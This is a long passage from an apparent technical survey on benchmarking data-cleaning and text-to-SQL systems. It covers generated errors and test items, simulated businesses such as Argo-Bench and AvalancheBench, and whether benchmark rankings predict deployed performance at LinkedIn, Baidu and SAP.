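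Suppose that inserting an x occurred four times and replacing 12 with 1x2 occurred twice. Both edits can be applied to the zip code 31215, but replacing the whole value 60612 cannot. So the program inserts an x at some position with probability 4/6, giving 3121x5 for example, and replaces 12 with 1x2 with probability 2/6, giving 31x215. When a table has too few known errors to learn from, the program predicts each cell from the rest of its row. If it assigns a probability above 90% to a different value, it treats the two values as another pair.

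The detector then trains on the labelled cells and the new errors together. These are its F1 scores on five datasets, next to the same detector without the generated errors and with extra human labels instead (up to 5,000 more cells):

| Dataset | Source of its errors | Labels only | Extra labels | Generated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Injected typos | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Soccer | Injected by rule | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
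| Adult (census records) | Injected by rule | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Food inspections | Real | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Animal captures | Real | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The labels were few only relative to the size of the table. The detector started from 5% of the soccer table, or 10,000 rows. In a separate run with 1%, or 2,000 rows, it still reached 0.93.

Heidari and colleagues also compared training on learned edits with training on random corruptions. Learned edits scored 0.95 against 0.21 on the soccer data, and 0.98 against 0.79 on the census data. They ran this comparison only on the three datasets whose errors a program had injected, so the method was largely recovering that program's rules. The results are therefore weaker support for learning from real examples than the scores suggest. On the food inspections, where the errors are real, generated errors added less than a point to an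 already high score. On the animal data they added 50 points, which is the paper's best evidence that the method works outside artificial conditions.

### Injected errors and real ones

The rule-made errors in the soccer and census data came from BART, a program for inserting errors into clean databases, which Arocena, Glavic and colleagues introduced in *Messing Up with Bart*. BART is useful for benchmarks because the user controls the errors, and because it records every cell it changes, which gives a complete answer key without manual labelling. Real dirty data offers no such control, and somebody has to find its errors before anyone can score a detector on them.

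Injected errors differ from real ones in form, mix and frequency. On form, *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BART changing the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". People seldom make such mistakes, and a spelling checker would catch them. A real table of flights has entries such as "Not available" under the arrival time, which break none of the rules BART would use.

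Heidari and colleagues' data offer a check on the mix of error types. Typos made up 76% of the errors in the soccer table and 70% in the census table, and the rest were swaps, where a valid value sits in the wrong place. In the food inspections table, 24% were typos and 76% were swaps. Results on the first two tables would overstate the overall ability of a detector that is good at spotting odd strings of letters.

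The error rate in test data matters because it changes a detector's precision. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) still tests detectors on clean tables in which a program has corrupted 10, 20 or 30% of the cells. Liu and colleagues list 13 tables with naturally occurring errors. The median error rate is 7.3%, and five tables are below 3%. If a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good cells, 92% of its flags are right at an error rate of 20%. At 0.5%, only 18% are right, and the person reviewing the flags would soon stop reading them.

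Liu and colleagues built TableEG, a language model meant to generate more realistic errors. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on labelled real errors from 12 datasets, training it to create, find and correct errors. Given some clean rows and a type of error, it picks a cell and proposes a wrong value. For the title "Forrest Gump" it proposed "The Truman Show", a real film but the wrong one for that row, and for the running time it proposed "521 min".

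TableEG scored 78% on the team's scale of similarity to real errors, while BART and a GPT-3.5 model not trained for the task scored about 50%. The scale uses TableEG's own internal representations to measure similarity, so it may favour TableEG. A simpler measure compares how errors are distributed across columns. On the flights table, TableEG's distribution overlapped with the real one by 82%, compared with 35% for BART and 45% for GPT-3.5. On a table of beers, TableEG's overlap was only 40%, but the others scored even lower.

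The team also ran three existing detectors on generated and on real errors. Each cell gives the F1 score on generated errors and then on real ones:

| Dataset | Raha | Holistic | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Movies | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Companies | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing survey | 0.59 / 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

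Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors' scores on generated and real errors align closely on nearly all the datasets. That is fair for flights and movies, but on the marketing survey Raha did far better on the generated errors than on the real ones, even though that survey was among TableEG's training data. On every dataset, the detectors ranked in the same order on generated errors as on real ones, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants to choose a detector. However, the detectors' scores are so far apart that this order is fairly easy to reproduce. The team also didn't run the detectors on BART's errors, so the comparison can't show whether crude injected errors would have given the same order with less effort.

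### Scoring on expert items that never served as seeds

The main safeguard for any generated set is a group of expert items that the generator never saw. It has to be set aside at the start:

1. Divide the expert items into seeds and test items before generating anything. Divide them by author or by date, because a random split puts near-copies on both sides.
2. Generate from the seeds only, including any fine-tuning of the model that writes the questions.
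3. Run several systems on both the generated items and the expert test items. Include a weak system and one that uses the same model family as the generator.
4. Compare the scores at each level of difficulty, then the order of the systems.

The expert items will also show what the generated data leaves out, if the analyst looks beyond the scores. A template method can only produce query structures that appear in its seeds. The analyst can reduce each expert test query to its template and count how many of those templates never occur among the generated items. If 40 of 100 are missing, the generated set covers at most 60% of the query types in the expert test, however many thousand items it holds. For error data, the analyst can list the mistakes that customers or auditors reported and mark the kinds that the generator never makes. Neither check works well if the same few people wrote the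 seeds and the test. ScienceBenchmark's two sets came from one team, so a question that nobody on the team thought of is absent from both.

Generated test items are commonly easier than human-written ones in areas other than databases too. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. The new items were often valid under the original guidelines and cost far less, but models found them easier than the human-written ones. If a test is too easy, it can't distinguish between models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) includes a set generated by GPT-4.1-mini on which every model scored near 100%, and the correlation with scores on human-written questions was only 0.28. With a better generator,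 the generated and human-written tests ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92).

The third step includes a weak system to detect generated items that are too easy to be useful for comparison. A score of 95% on the generated items and 40% on the expert ones would show this problem. Reweighting by difficulty can correct a moderate mismatch, but it needs enough hard items. The EU research set has only 20 extra hard pairs among 1,306, and a score on 20 items can be off by 20 points.

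A generated test may also favour systems that resemble the generator. The direct evidence comes from document search and question answering, and nobody seems to have tested this on data tasks. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search tests with generated questions and relevance labels overrated systems that use language models. GPT-4 also gave higher marks than human judges did, and favoured systems and questions similar to its own output. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), five models answered questions about document collections, and their ranking on generated questions differed substantially from their ranking on human ones, and in some cases was reversed.

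In a data task, the same bias would give the system that shares the generator's model family a larger lead on the generated items than on the expert items. For example, that system might score 80% to a rival's 70% on 1,000 generated items, but 62% to 63% on 100 expert items, a change of 11 points. If the two systems disagree on about a fifth of the items, the standard error of that change is just under 5 points, so the bias is probably real but its size is uncertain. A second check is to generate another set with a model from a different company and see whether the order of the systems changes.

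Finding wrong labels requires people to check a sample, as Zhang and colleagues did. Automatic filters help. According to *SemanticAgent* (2026), recent pipelines discard queries that don't run, use critic models to correct mistakes, or compare each question with a plain-language explanation of its query. But a model's quality ratings are a poor substitute for an expert's. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a scoring model rated generated questions much higher after another model reworded them to sound human without changing their content, and the reworded questions outscored ones written by experts. The automatic scale in *RingSQL* also favours generated questions, rating the naturalness of most at around 90, compared with 79 for Spider's human-written ones.

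If a generated set passes these checks, developers can use it for daily work, such as confirming that a change hasn't broken anything, and save the expert items for scores that somebody will act on. When a system fails an expert item and a developer writes new seeds to cover the gap, that item has in effect become a seed, and an expert has to replace it before the next scoring.

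## Simulating a business when real data cannot be released

Generated questions, such as those that programs build from seed examples, still need a database to run on, and companies rarely release the databases that matter most, such as ledgers, payroll and customer records. Several teams have therefore simulated a whole business, with its customers, orders and frauds, and produced the tables the business would have kept.

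### The case for a synthetic test

The first advantage of a simulation is that its facts are certain. Better annotators could fix many of the errors that audits found in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, but some answers aren't in real data. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argo-Bench* that undetected fraud leaves no label, and that a company never observes the outcome of an option it rejected. Someone who simulates a delivery company chooses which couriers steal, so they can grade a list of suspects exactly.

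A simulation also lets the evaluator change one thing and keep everything else the same. *HighlightBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with images of tables, making seven versions of each table with identical contents. One had no markup, three marked the right answer with a highlight, an underline or bold type, and three marked a wrong cell in the same ways. When asked to find the largest value in a column, the model Qwen3-VL-8B did better than on the plain table if the mark was on the right cell, and worse if it was on a wrong one. When it only had to read the value at a given row and column, its accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.5% on all seven versions, so it could read the tables and the marks alone were changing its answers. Published tables would hide this effect, because authors usually put the best value in bold, and a model that always picks the bold cell looks as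 if it can compare numbers.

Synthetic questions can also rank systems in the same order as real ones. Wang and colleagues scored eight models on 1,015 synthetic questions and on 2,268 that people wrote about tables in scientific papers, and the two sets ranked the models identically. The models' scores ranged from about 1% to 75%, though, and such a wide spread makes the ranking easy to reproduce. The sets also differed in which kinds of question were hard. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 82% of the synthetic retrieval questions and 60% of the real ones, but on questions about recognising markup it got 33% of the synthetic ones right and 57% of the real ones.

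A simulated business puts nobody's privacy at risk, so a team can publish all of it. The team can also generate a new version once the old one's answers have been memorised. Tomitsuka's team released one simulated world and scores its leaderboard on a second, with different customers, couriers and answers. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google platform that produced a simulated bank in about 21 minutes and a retail chain with 1,400 tables in just under 12 hours. A developer can still learn the simulator's patterns across versions, because the same program generates all of them.

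### From a hidden world to its records

Template filling takes its answers from finished tables, whereas a simulation starts with events and works forward to the tables:

1. Specify a world, including facts that no table will state.
2. Run it, and write down only the records that such a business would keep.
3. Ask questions about the world.
4. Work out the answers from the hidden facts, and give the system only the records and the questions.

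The Google team's small example simulates a coffee shop over 14 days. On day 3 the shop starts recording which milk each customer chose, and on day 10 it adopts a policy on staff drinks. The final sales table has a milk column that is empty for the first days, and it includes some sales of $0. The data also includes an old copy of the table and two memos explaining the changes. If someone asked how many oat-milk drinks the shop has sold, an annotator who saw only the final tables would have to guess whether to count the $0 rows. The simulator's log, which is hidden from the tested system, records that these rows are staff drinks and that a memo excludes them.

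*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the data company Snowflake, describes this setup as a tuple (Z, X, Q, A). Z is the hidden world, X is the data generated from it, Q is the questions, and A is the answers, which come from Z. The system being tested receives X and Q. In one of the three tasks, a travel agency wants to know whether polished ads get more clicks than natural-looking photos. In Z, polish has no direct effect on clicks, but the agency uses it more often for popular subjects such as festivals. Polished ads therefore look 8.35% better overall, but the gap shrinks to 3.88% when comparing ads with the same subject. No table lists the subjects, so the system has to look at the pictures to identify them.

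An item can be unfair even when Z is known, because the records may not reveal a fact needed to answer it. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies that run products such as Salesforce and Slack. One early question linked recorded calls to customers through an internal ID that the simulated products never display. The stored answer was right, but no user could have found it. The team now checks that every such fact can be retrieved through the interfaces the system uses, and rejects the question if it can't. For each task, Tomitsuka's team writes a reference solution that uses only the warehouse.

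The wording of a question can also be unclear. One Argo-Bench task asks how many orders the platform turned away because kitchens were full. The answer key counts refusals by the platform, but all 47 runs counted something else, usually orders that restaurants had rejected. When the team spelled out the distinction, 18 of 47 runs passed. In another task, the key listed 249 couriers to remove, but the platform had already deactivated 138 of them. The team could trace that mistake and regrade every run, which is much harder when people write the key from real data.

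### Whether the distributions matter

AvalancheBench has 58 questions in three tasks, on customer reviews, ad images and support documents. The system being tested receives all of a task's questions at once, as an analyst preparing a report would. Domain experts reviewed the simulated world and the questions for realism. To check the generated text and documents, the team paired samples with human-made ones in random order, asked an expert which was synthetic, and revised the generator until experts did little better than chance.

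The experts did not check the distributions, meaning how often each thing happens in the world. The paper's reason is that a system should ideally solve the task "regardless of the underlying data distribution". But real systems take shortcuts, and whether the benchmark exposes them depends on the distribution.

Suppose festival ads get clicks from 10% of viewers and hotel-room ads from 4%, whether the ads are polished or casual. If 80% of the polished ads and 20% of the casual ones show festivals, polished ads average 8.8% and casual ones 5.2%. A careless system that compares only these averages will wrongly report that polish increases clicks. If half of each kind show festivals, both average 7%, and the same system will correctly report no effect, even though the question and the tables haven't changed. A careless system that reads images very accurately could beat a careful one in the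 second case and lose to it in the first, so the distribution can change the ranking as well as the scores. Kłeczek and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that they can adjust the difficulty by changing how often polished ads go with appealing subjects.

The best score, 0.82 out of 1, therefore applies to only one configuration of the simulation's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved it running in CoCo, Snowflake's own agent software, and scored 0.80 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.75 in CoCo and 0.67 in Claude Code. Both models scored higher in Snowflake's software, but Snowflake also led the benchmark's development and its engine did the AI processing inside the queries, so an outside replication would be welcome. The grading is also less certain than the facts behind it. Three language models judged each answer and agreed unanimously on 67% of them, and the team has not yet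 compared their judgments with those of human graders.

The breakdown of errors in four of the five set-ups is more useful to someone building a system. Misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of the lost points, and wrong output from the engine's AI functions for only 2.5%. In a separate count by where the error came from, 29% of the lost points were on questions that reused a wrong result from an earlier one, which is the avalanche in the title.

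A company could replace some of the invented rates with its own. In the support task, tickets cite the wrong document 16% of the time, and 12% of the documents concern a similar but different product. A support manager could estimate the company's own rates by reading a hundred tickets and a list of its documents. If the company's tickets cite the wrong document 40% of the time, the published score probably overstates performance on them.

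### A food delivery company with 81 million orders

Argo-Bench simulates a food delivery platform in New York City during 2024. Tomitsuka's team at TextQL, a company that makes AI data analysts, published it in October 2026. They chose food delivery because delivery apps must report their orders, fees and courier pay to the city, which publishes the totals every quarter. The team used 34 public datasets and reports in three ways. Some supplied real entities, such as the city's 45,834 restaurants. Others supplied only a pattern, such as how long couriers' shifts last, and the published totals served as calibration targets.

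The simulation's economic figures fall within 5% of the city's in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons. In the other three, all after the minimum courier pay rate rose in April 2024, simulated courier pay is 6 to 9% too high. No language model wrote any of the records. The program stores them in the same layout as Oracle's business software, in 235 tables with 7.5 billion rows.

There are 210 tasks, and the system has to act on most of them by filing a forecast, dividing up a budget, publishing a dashboard table or banning accounts. The grader then works out what the action would have cost or saved. One task concerns couriers who split false "never arrived" refunds with regular customers. There are 243 of them, and they cost the platform $34,077 in refunds, or about $140 each. Removing an honest courier typically destroys $384 of profit, and every removal costs $2 to review. So the courier part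 of the score is roughly

cost = 140 × missed + 2 × caught + 386 × wrongly removed

score = 100 × (1 − cost / 34,077)

A system that catches 200 dishonest couriers but also removes 20 honest ones incurs a cost of $14,140 and scores 59. Its F1 would be 0.86, which looks much better because F1 gives the same weight to a wrongly removed courier as to a missed one.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 14 models, scoring 95 or higher on 34.8% of the tasks and averaging 59.5 points. Nine of the models averaged below 35. Failed runs often did careful work on the wrong thing. One marketing task, for example, depended on who counted as a member when a message went out. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days, but their contract stays open for weeks. Of the 47 runs, 24 relied on the contract dates. The three runs that passed used the billing history instead and compared the result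 with orders that had received a member's discount.

A score based on consequences depends on how accurately the simulator models people's behavior. In one task the system had to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. Opus's plan saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million, and GPT-6 Astra's lost $86,281. The results differed because bonuses in the simulator mostly replace the extra pay that couriers get at busy times, so a plan does well if it cuts the bonuses that replace the least. Couriers in New York may not respond that way, and a company that wants to cut its own bonuses would need an experiment to find out.

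Simulated data can also reveal the answers. Ordinary refunds for missing items charge the restaurant 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the price. When the team inserted fraudulent refunds and innocent lookalikes, the program added random noise to that share. Of the 424,807 refunds, 664 had other percentages, all at the 98 restaurants where the team had inserted refunds, so one pass through the table finds every candidate. In 13 of 16 runs on the widest searches, the two leading models froze payments only within that group. The team disclosed the flaw and kept the tasks, which now test whether a system can tell fraud from its lookalikes but not whether it can find fraud.

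### What only the author can put in

Here is how the two benchmarks compare on the five parts of a test that have to match the intended use:

| Part | AvalancheBench | Argo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few documented tables, with reviews, images and documents | 235 linked tables, calibrated to city totals, with no leftovers from older systems |
| Questions | Business briefs that experts reviewed | Requests that vary from vague to detailed |
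| Supplied context | Everything needed, including written policies | The warehouse, with no glossary |
| Scoring | Three language models apply a rubric | Simulated costs and savings, or exact values |
| Mix of tasks | Three tasks with equal weight | Whatever the team wrote; about a third are forecasts |

A simulator can match the size and layout of a real company's data, its published totals and the way its requests are worded. It can also score mistakes by what they would cost the business, which most real test sets don't do. A company can easily correct the mix of tasks by reweighting the results to match its own request log. The data are the weak point, because a simulated company has only the problems that someone built into it.

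Argo-Bench's team asked three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience to review the design. They found it mostly realistic, but said the most significant difference from their customers' systems was that the warehouse has no abandoned tables overlapping the current ones and no figures that disagree. Tomitsuka and colleagues left these out on purpose, arguing that including them would make the right answer depend on undocumented conventions. AvalancheBench likewise keeps its tables few and documented, so that failures can be attributed to the analysis rather than to the search for the right column. Both choices make errors easier to diagnose, but they also remove difficulties like the customer-added columns in the SAP tables.

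The argument about ambiguity is weaker for a simulation than for a real warehouse, because whoever builds a simulated company can decide which table is right. In SynthCorp, the messy data results from simulated events. Its retail chain overwrote customers' loyalty levels on 26 August, and one question asks for the number of Bronze members as of 21 August. The current table gives 880, while a history table gives the correct 826. Claude Opus 5.5 got this wrong in all 12 of its runs. The first draft of the gold query was also wrong, and the event log exposed the mistake.

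Zhang and colleagues at Google include five complications in their benchmark: unfamiliar business terms, rules that appear only in documents, summaries alongside detailed rows, redundant copies and schema changes. On their benchmark, Opus scored 54.6% when it saw only the schema and 88.8% when it could search all the files. The same model met the 95-point mark on about a third of Argo-Bench. The two benchmarks score different things, but both simulate businesses with hundreds of tables, and the gap between the results shows how much the difficulty depends on what the designers include. Tomitsuka and colleagues accordingly say their benchmark compares agents and doesn't estimate performance on a real company's warehouse.

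Even SynthCorp's messy data is better documented than a real office's. A question passes its checks only if the tables, documents or catalogue contain evidence of whatever affects the answer, and 93% of the documents include pieces of SQL. In a real office, people often fix problems without leaving a record. For example, an engineer may have loaded six weeks of sales twice in 2019 and told two colleagues to halve the figures. An analyst couldn't find this by searching and should ask someone. A simulation could include this case only if it also included a colleague to ask.

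A simulated business can score high on realism and still leave out features of a real one. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, raised the average realism of 23 simulated companies from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100. But the generator and the scorecard read their targets from the same table, and three of the 13 targets are estimates. If a target is wrong, the generator reproduces the error and the data still scores well. The generator also plants flaws such as duplicates and empty fields in a fixed 3% of records. In a real company, one bad import may have put thousands of duplicates in a single table and none anywhere else.

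A company that builds its own simulation can draw on its record of past reporting mistakes, which is a better source than imagination. Each wrong figure that reached a manager had a cause, such as a renamed status code or two departments defining an active customer differently. The company can add each cause to the simulation as an event, run the system with and without it, and see which causes lower the score. The simulation will still lack mistakes that nobody noticed, so the company should also test the system on a few dozen real questions using the real database.

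## Measuring whether a benchmark predicts deployed performance

A company that builds its test from a query log, a generator or a simulated business still has to check whether the scores predict deployed performance. Few benchmark makers do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 AI benchmarks of many kinds and reports that few developers, if any, had checked whether their benchmark measures the ability it names. Models' rankings often correlated only weakly across safety benchmarks meant to cover the same concept.

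### Choosing the outcome to predict

The choice of outcome changes how good a benchmark looks. LinkedIn runs an internal chatbot that writes SQL, mainly for staff who know little of the language. Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*, published several figures for it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Queries that compile, on an internal test | 96% |
| Surveyed users who rated its queries at least passable | 95% |
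| Test answers that experts rated 3 or more out of 5 | 77% |
| Test answers that experts rated 4 or 5 | 53% |
| Surveyed users who rated its queries very good or excellent | 39% |
| Chat sessions after which the user pasted the chatbot's code into the SQL editor | 33% |

A benchmark score of 50% would look like a good forecast next to the 53% and a hopeless one next to the 95%.

Expert ratings come closest to what most buyers mean by accuracy, but they depend on the rubric. LinkedIn's rubric let experts give a 4 to a query with a small flaw that a non-expert could fix, and its example is a wrong date filter. Anyone who ran that query without spotting the flaw would report the wrong figure, so the share of answers that were right as they stood is probably well below 53%. Experts also disagree. *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the analytics firm Merkle had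 three experts label 150 questions from its clients' live systems, all three agreed on 82%.

A benchmark score also depends on how reviewers check the answers. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese search company Baidu built to answer its staff's data questions. The researchers compared each result with a gold result and sent only the mismatches to three database administrators, who could overrule the mark if at least two of them agreed. This method gives credit to good answers that differ from the gold result, but it can only raise the score, because nobody checks wrong queries whose results match by luck. The standard was also generous. When one user asked for "yesterday's interaction metrics" for an app, the gold query added up eight metrics, including clicks, likes and comments, but any one of the eight counted as a correct answer.

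The second possible outcome is whether people use an answer without correcting it. This is easy to measure, because the software can record when someone pastes a query and whether they edit it first. But a person who can't read SQL will use a wrong query as readily as a right one. The measure would also miss a perfect answer to a LinkedIn employee who only wanted to know which table to use, because they would paste nothing, and finding data is among the chatbot's most popular uses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, warns that people who click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a self-selected group whose chats may differ from typical ones. It treats the trend over time as informative but the absolute rate as a poor guide to general use.

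Silent wrong answers, where a query runs and returns a plausible but incorrect figure without anyone noticing, are usually the most harmful outcome. Lian and colleagues describe how one can arise in CoeusBI at Baidu. The system first classifies each question as new or a follow-up. If it mistakes a new question for a follow-up, it reuses the tables from the previous answer. When those tables contain a column with the right name but a different meaning, the user gets a wrong number and no error message. The classification is right about 98% of the time, and the screen shows which measures and groupings the system chose, so an attentive user can catch the remaining errors.

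Complaint logs don't contain silent errors, so somebody has to check a random sample of all the answers. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 3% of answers are silently wrong, a sample of 100 will include none of them about one time in twenty. A system can also lower its error count by declining difficult requests, so evaluators should report the error rate alongside the share of requests the system answered.

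If the users are analysts who read the SQL before they run it, expert-rated correctness is probably the best outcome to predict. If they are managers who see only a chart, silent errors matter more, and a system that answers fewer questions may be the better choice.

### Predicting the order of systems

The usual measure of whether a benchmark puts systems in the right order is Spearman's rank correlation. For n systems without ties, it is

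r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's place on the benchmark and its place in use. Suppose a company deploys five systems and finds this:

| System | Place on benchmark | Place in use | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 8, so r = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Five systems can finish in 120 different orders, and 21 of those give 0.6 or more, so a benchmark with no connection to the outcome would do this well more than one time in six. With five systems, only a coefficient of 0.9 or higher is unlikely to arise by chance (5 orders in 120). With nine systems, 0.6 would be about as unlikely. The coefficient also doesn't show that a buyer who picked the benchmark's leader would have ended up with the third-best system.

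Results from public benchmarks show how much the coefficient depends on which systems are in the comparison. *R³-SQL* (2026) scores five methods of choosing the best among several candidate queries:

| Method | BIRD | EHRSQL | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³-SQL | 75.0% | 46.3% | 87.2% |
| CHASE-SQL | 73.3% | 44.4% | 86.2% |
| Contextual-SQL | 73.1% | 41.4% | 86.4% |
| XiYan-SQL | 72.0% | 43.4% | 85.9% |
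| CSC-SQL | 71.6% | 41.0% | 86.6% |

Accuracy falls by almost 30 points from BIRD to the hospital benchmark EHRSQL, but the systems' ranking hardly changes (r = 0.9). The correlation between BIRD and Spider is only 0.3. However, all five Spider scores lie within 1.3 points of each other, so their order could easily be chance, and a low correlation among systems with nearly equal scores is weak evidence against a benchmark. Errors in the answer key can also lower the correlation. Correcting BIRD's key reshuffled the ranking of the 16 agents that Jin and Zhu tested.

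### Six systems on BIRD and at Baidu

The CoeusBI paper comes closest to the comparison a buyer of a text-to-SQL system would want, because Lian and colleagues ran the same six setups on BIRD and on questions from Baidu's own business. The Baidu questions included 171 single questions, on databases with 148 tables and 25,258 columns, and 144 questions in conversations of two or three turns.

| Set-up | BIRD | Baidu, single questions | Baidu, conversations |
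|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-SQL | 73.3% | 42.7% | 28.5% |
| CoeusBI with DeepSeek-V3 | 71.4% | 86.5% | 83.3% |
| CoeusBI with QwenCoder | 70.6% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| SiriusBI | 69.0% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| MAC-SQL | 60.1% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| DIN-SQL | 59.7% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The leader on BIRD ranked fifth of six at Baidu on both single questions and conversations. The rank correlation between BIRD and the Baidu results is 0.37 for single questions and 0.43 for conversations. Neither is distinguishable from chance, which would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

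The comparison has several weaknesses. Two of the six entries are the same system with different models, and its developers designed it for Baidu's data and supplied it with Baidu's business vocabulary. Without those two entries, only four systems remain, and the correlations are 0.2 and 0.4. The scoring also differs, because BIRD uses strict execution accuracy, while administrators rechecked the results on the Baidu questions. Three of the outside systems were not designed for conversations, so Lian's team had to extend their prompts.

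The difference in SQL dialect explains a little of XiYan-SQL's drop, since BIRD runs on SQLite and Baidu on ClickHouse. When the team repeated the single questions on SQLite, XiYan-SQL rose from 42.7% to 49.1%, still behind SiriusBI and MAC-SQL.

So the experiment can't give a reliable correlation, but the individual gaps are large enough to matter. Somebody at Baidu choosing between XiYan-SQL and SiriusBI by BIRD score would have picked the one that scored 15 points lower on Baidu's single questions.

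Results on BIRD also understated the value of the views that CoeusBI prepares, which are saved queries that present several joined tables as one. When Lian's team gave these views to DIN-SQL, running on a different model from the one in the table, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.4% on BIRD and from 6.0% to 23.5% on data from one Baidu business line. A developer who tested the views only on BIRD might reasonably have dropped them.

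### SAP's 557 prediction tasks

The largest comparison of rankings concerns tabular prediction. Earlier studies of private tables, including Goby, covered tasks such as column labelling but not prediction. In June 2026, Kim, Schambach and colleagues tested prediction on data held by SAP, where they work, in *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*.

EGI-Bench, short for Enterprise-Grade Internal Benchmark, contains 557 prediction tasks from SAP's internal collection, covering areas such as manufacturing, sales and supply chains. The researchers sampled 2,000 tasks, then dropped those on which a basic model was already nearly perfect or failed to beat a naive guess by at least 20%. Of the remaining tasks, 491 require the model to choose a category and 66 to predict a number. For comparison, the researchers took 260 tasks from six public collections. They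 also profiled 16 public tasks built from business data, but thought these too few for ranking models.

| Property | How the team measured it | SAP's tasks compared with the public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Share of columns that hold text or categories | Text dominates, where the public tasks are mostly numbers |
| Repetition | Bits per cell after compressing the table | More repetitive |
| Number of categories | Count of possible answers | More |
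| Imbalance | Frequency of the commonest category divided by the median frequency | More lopsided |
| Numbers to predict | Skew, and weight of extreme values | More skewed, with more extremes |
| Drift | Change in compressibility between training and test rows | More |

Some of these measures are crude. For example, the imbalance ratio can't exceed 2 for a task with two categories, because the median frequency is always 50%. Only ratios above 3 count as high, so a task with 99% "paid" and 1% "unpaid" isn't classified as highly imbalanced. SAP's tasks have more categories, which may explain part of the reported difference in imbalance.

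The drift measure, with E standing for bits per cell, is

drift = (E_train − min(E_train, E_test)) / max(E_train, E_test)

If the training rows need 8 bits per cell and the test rows need 7, drift is 1/8, which counts as high. If the two values are swapped, drift is zero, so the formula detects changes in only one direction. It also misses a change when the new content compresses as well as the old, such as when one set of customers replaces another. The evidence for the differences in text and repetition is stronger, and the text result agrees with the earlier profiles of SAP tables and Tableau workbooks.

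The team ran seven methods on both sets of tasks. Two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, are neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, and they can make predictions on a new table without further training. Both do very well on the public tasks. On EGI-Bench, the leading models from public benchmarks finished behind a Random Forest with default settings, a method from the early 2000s that averages the votes of many decision trees. SAP's own model, ConTextTab, did well on EGI-Bench and slightly worse than the leaders on the public tasks. AutoGluon, which prepares the data and combines several kinds of model, ranked about the same on both.

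There are good reasons for caution about this result:

- The data are private, so nobody outside SAP can repeat the test.
- SAP has an interest in ConTextTab's strong showing, and Schambach is one of that model's developers. ConTextTab reads text columns with a small language model, which would give it a genuine advantage here, but an outsider can't separate that from the choice of tasks.
- The filter removed 72% of the sample. If the basic model that did the filtering was itself a set of decision trees, it would have kept tasks on which trees find a pattern and dropped some on which only other methods do.
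- Each method ran with its default preparation of the data. A competent data scientist would probably convert text columns more carefully before giving them to TabPFN-2.5.
- Unless a benchmark came with its own split, the team divided rows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. In use, a model learns from last year's orders and predicts next month's. A random split mixes the two periods, so it hides the very drift that the team considers typical of business data.

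The Random Forest result is the most convincing part, because SAP gains nothing when a free method does well. It also suggests a simple check, which is to include an untuned Random Forest in any trial of prediction software. If an expensive product can't beat it on the company's own tables, the product's place on a public leaderboard hardly matters.

For nearly three quarters of the sampled tasks, the basic model was either almost perfect or barely better than guessing. A better model has little left to gain on the easy tasks, and for many of the others, the tables may not contain the answer. Kim and colleagues give the example of material number 1000023, which may be a turbine for one customer and a cardboard box for another. Only other fields, perhaps in other tables, show which it is.

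Newer models have appeared since June. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), from Neuralk, compares 15 models on 54 industrial tasks built from public data. Neuralk keeps the task selection and leaderboard private. The 95% intervals of the top four models overlap. LimiX-2 came first on industrial sensor data and Kumo-Tabular on software systems, while Neuralk's largest model ran out of memory on some of the biggest tables. The different winners fit SAP's finding that the best model depends on the kind of table, but they can't confirm the ranking on SAP's data.

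EGI-Bench compares scores on public data with scores on a company's stored data, so it also does not measure performance in use. A prediction that is accurate on stored data may still arrive too late for the planner or go unread.

### Predicting the level of accuracy

To turn a benchmark score into a forecast, a company weights the system's accuracy on each type of request (a) by that type's share of its own workload (w):

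forecast = Σ (w × a)

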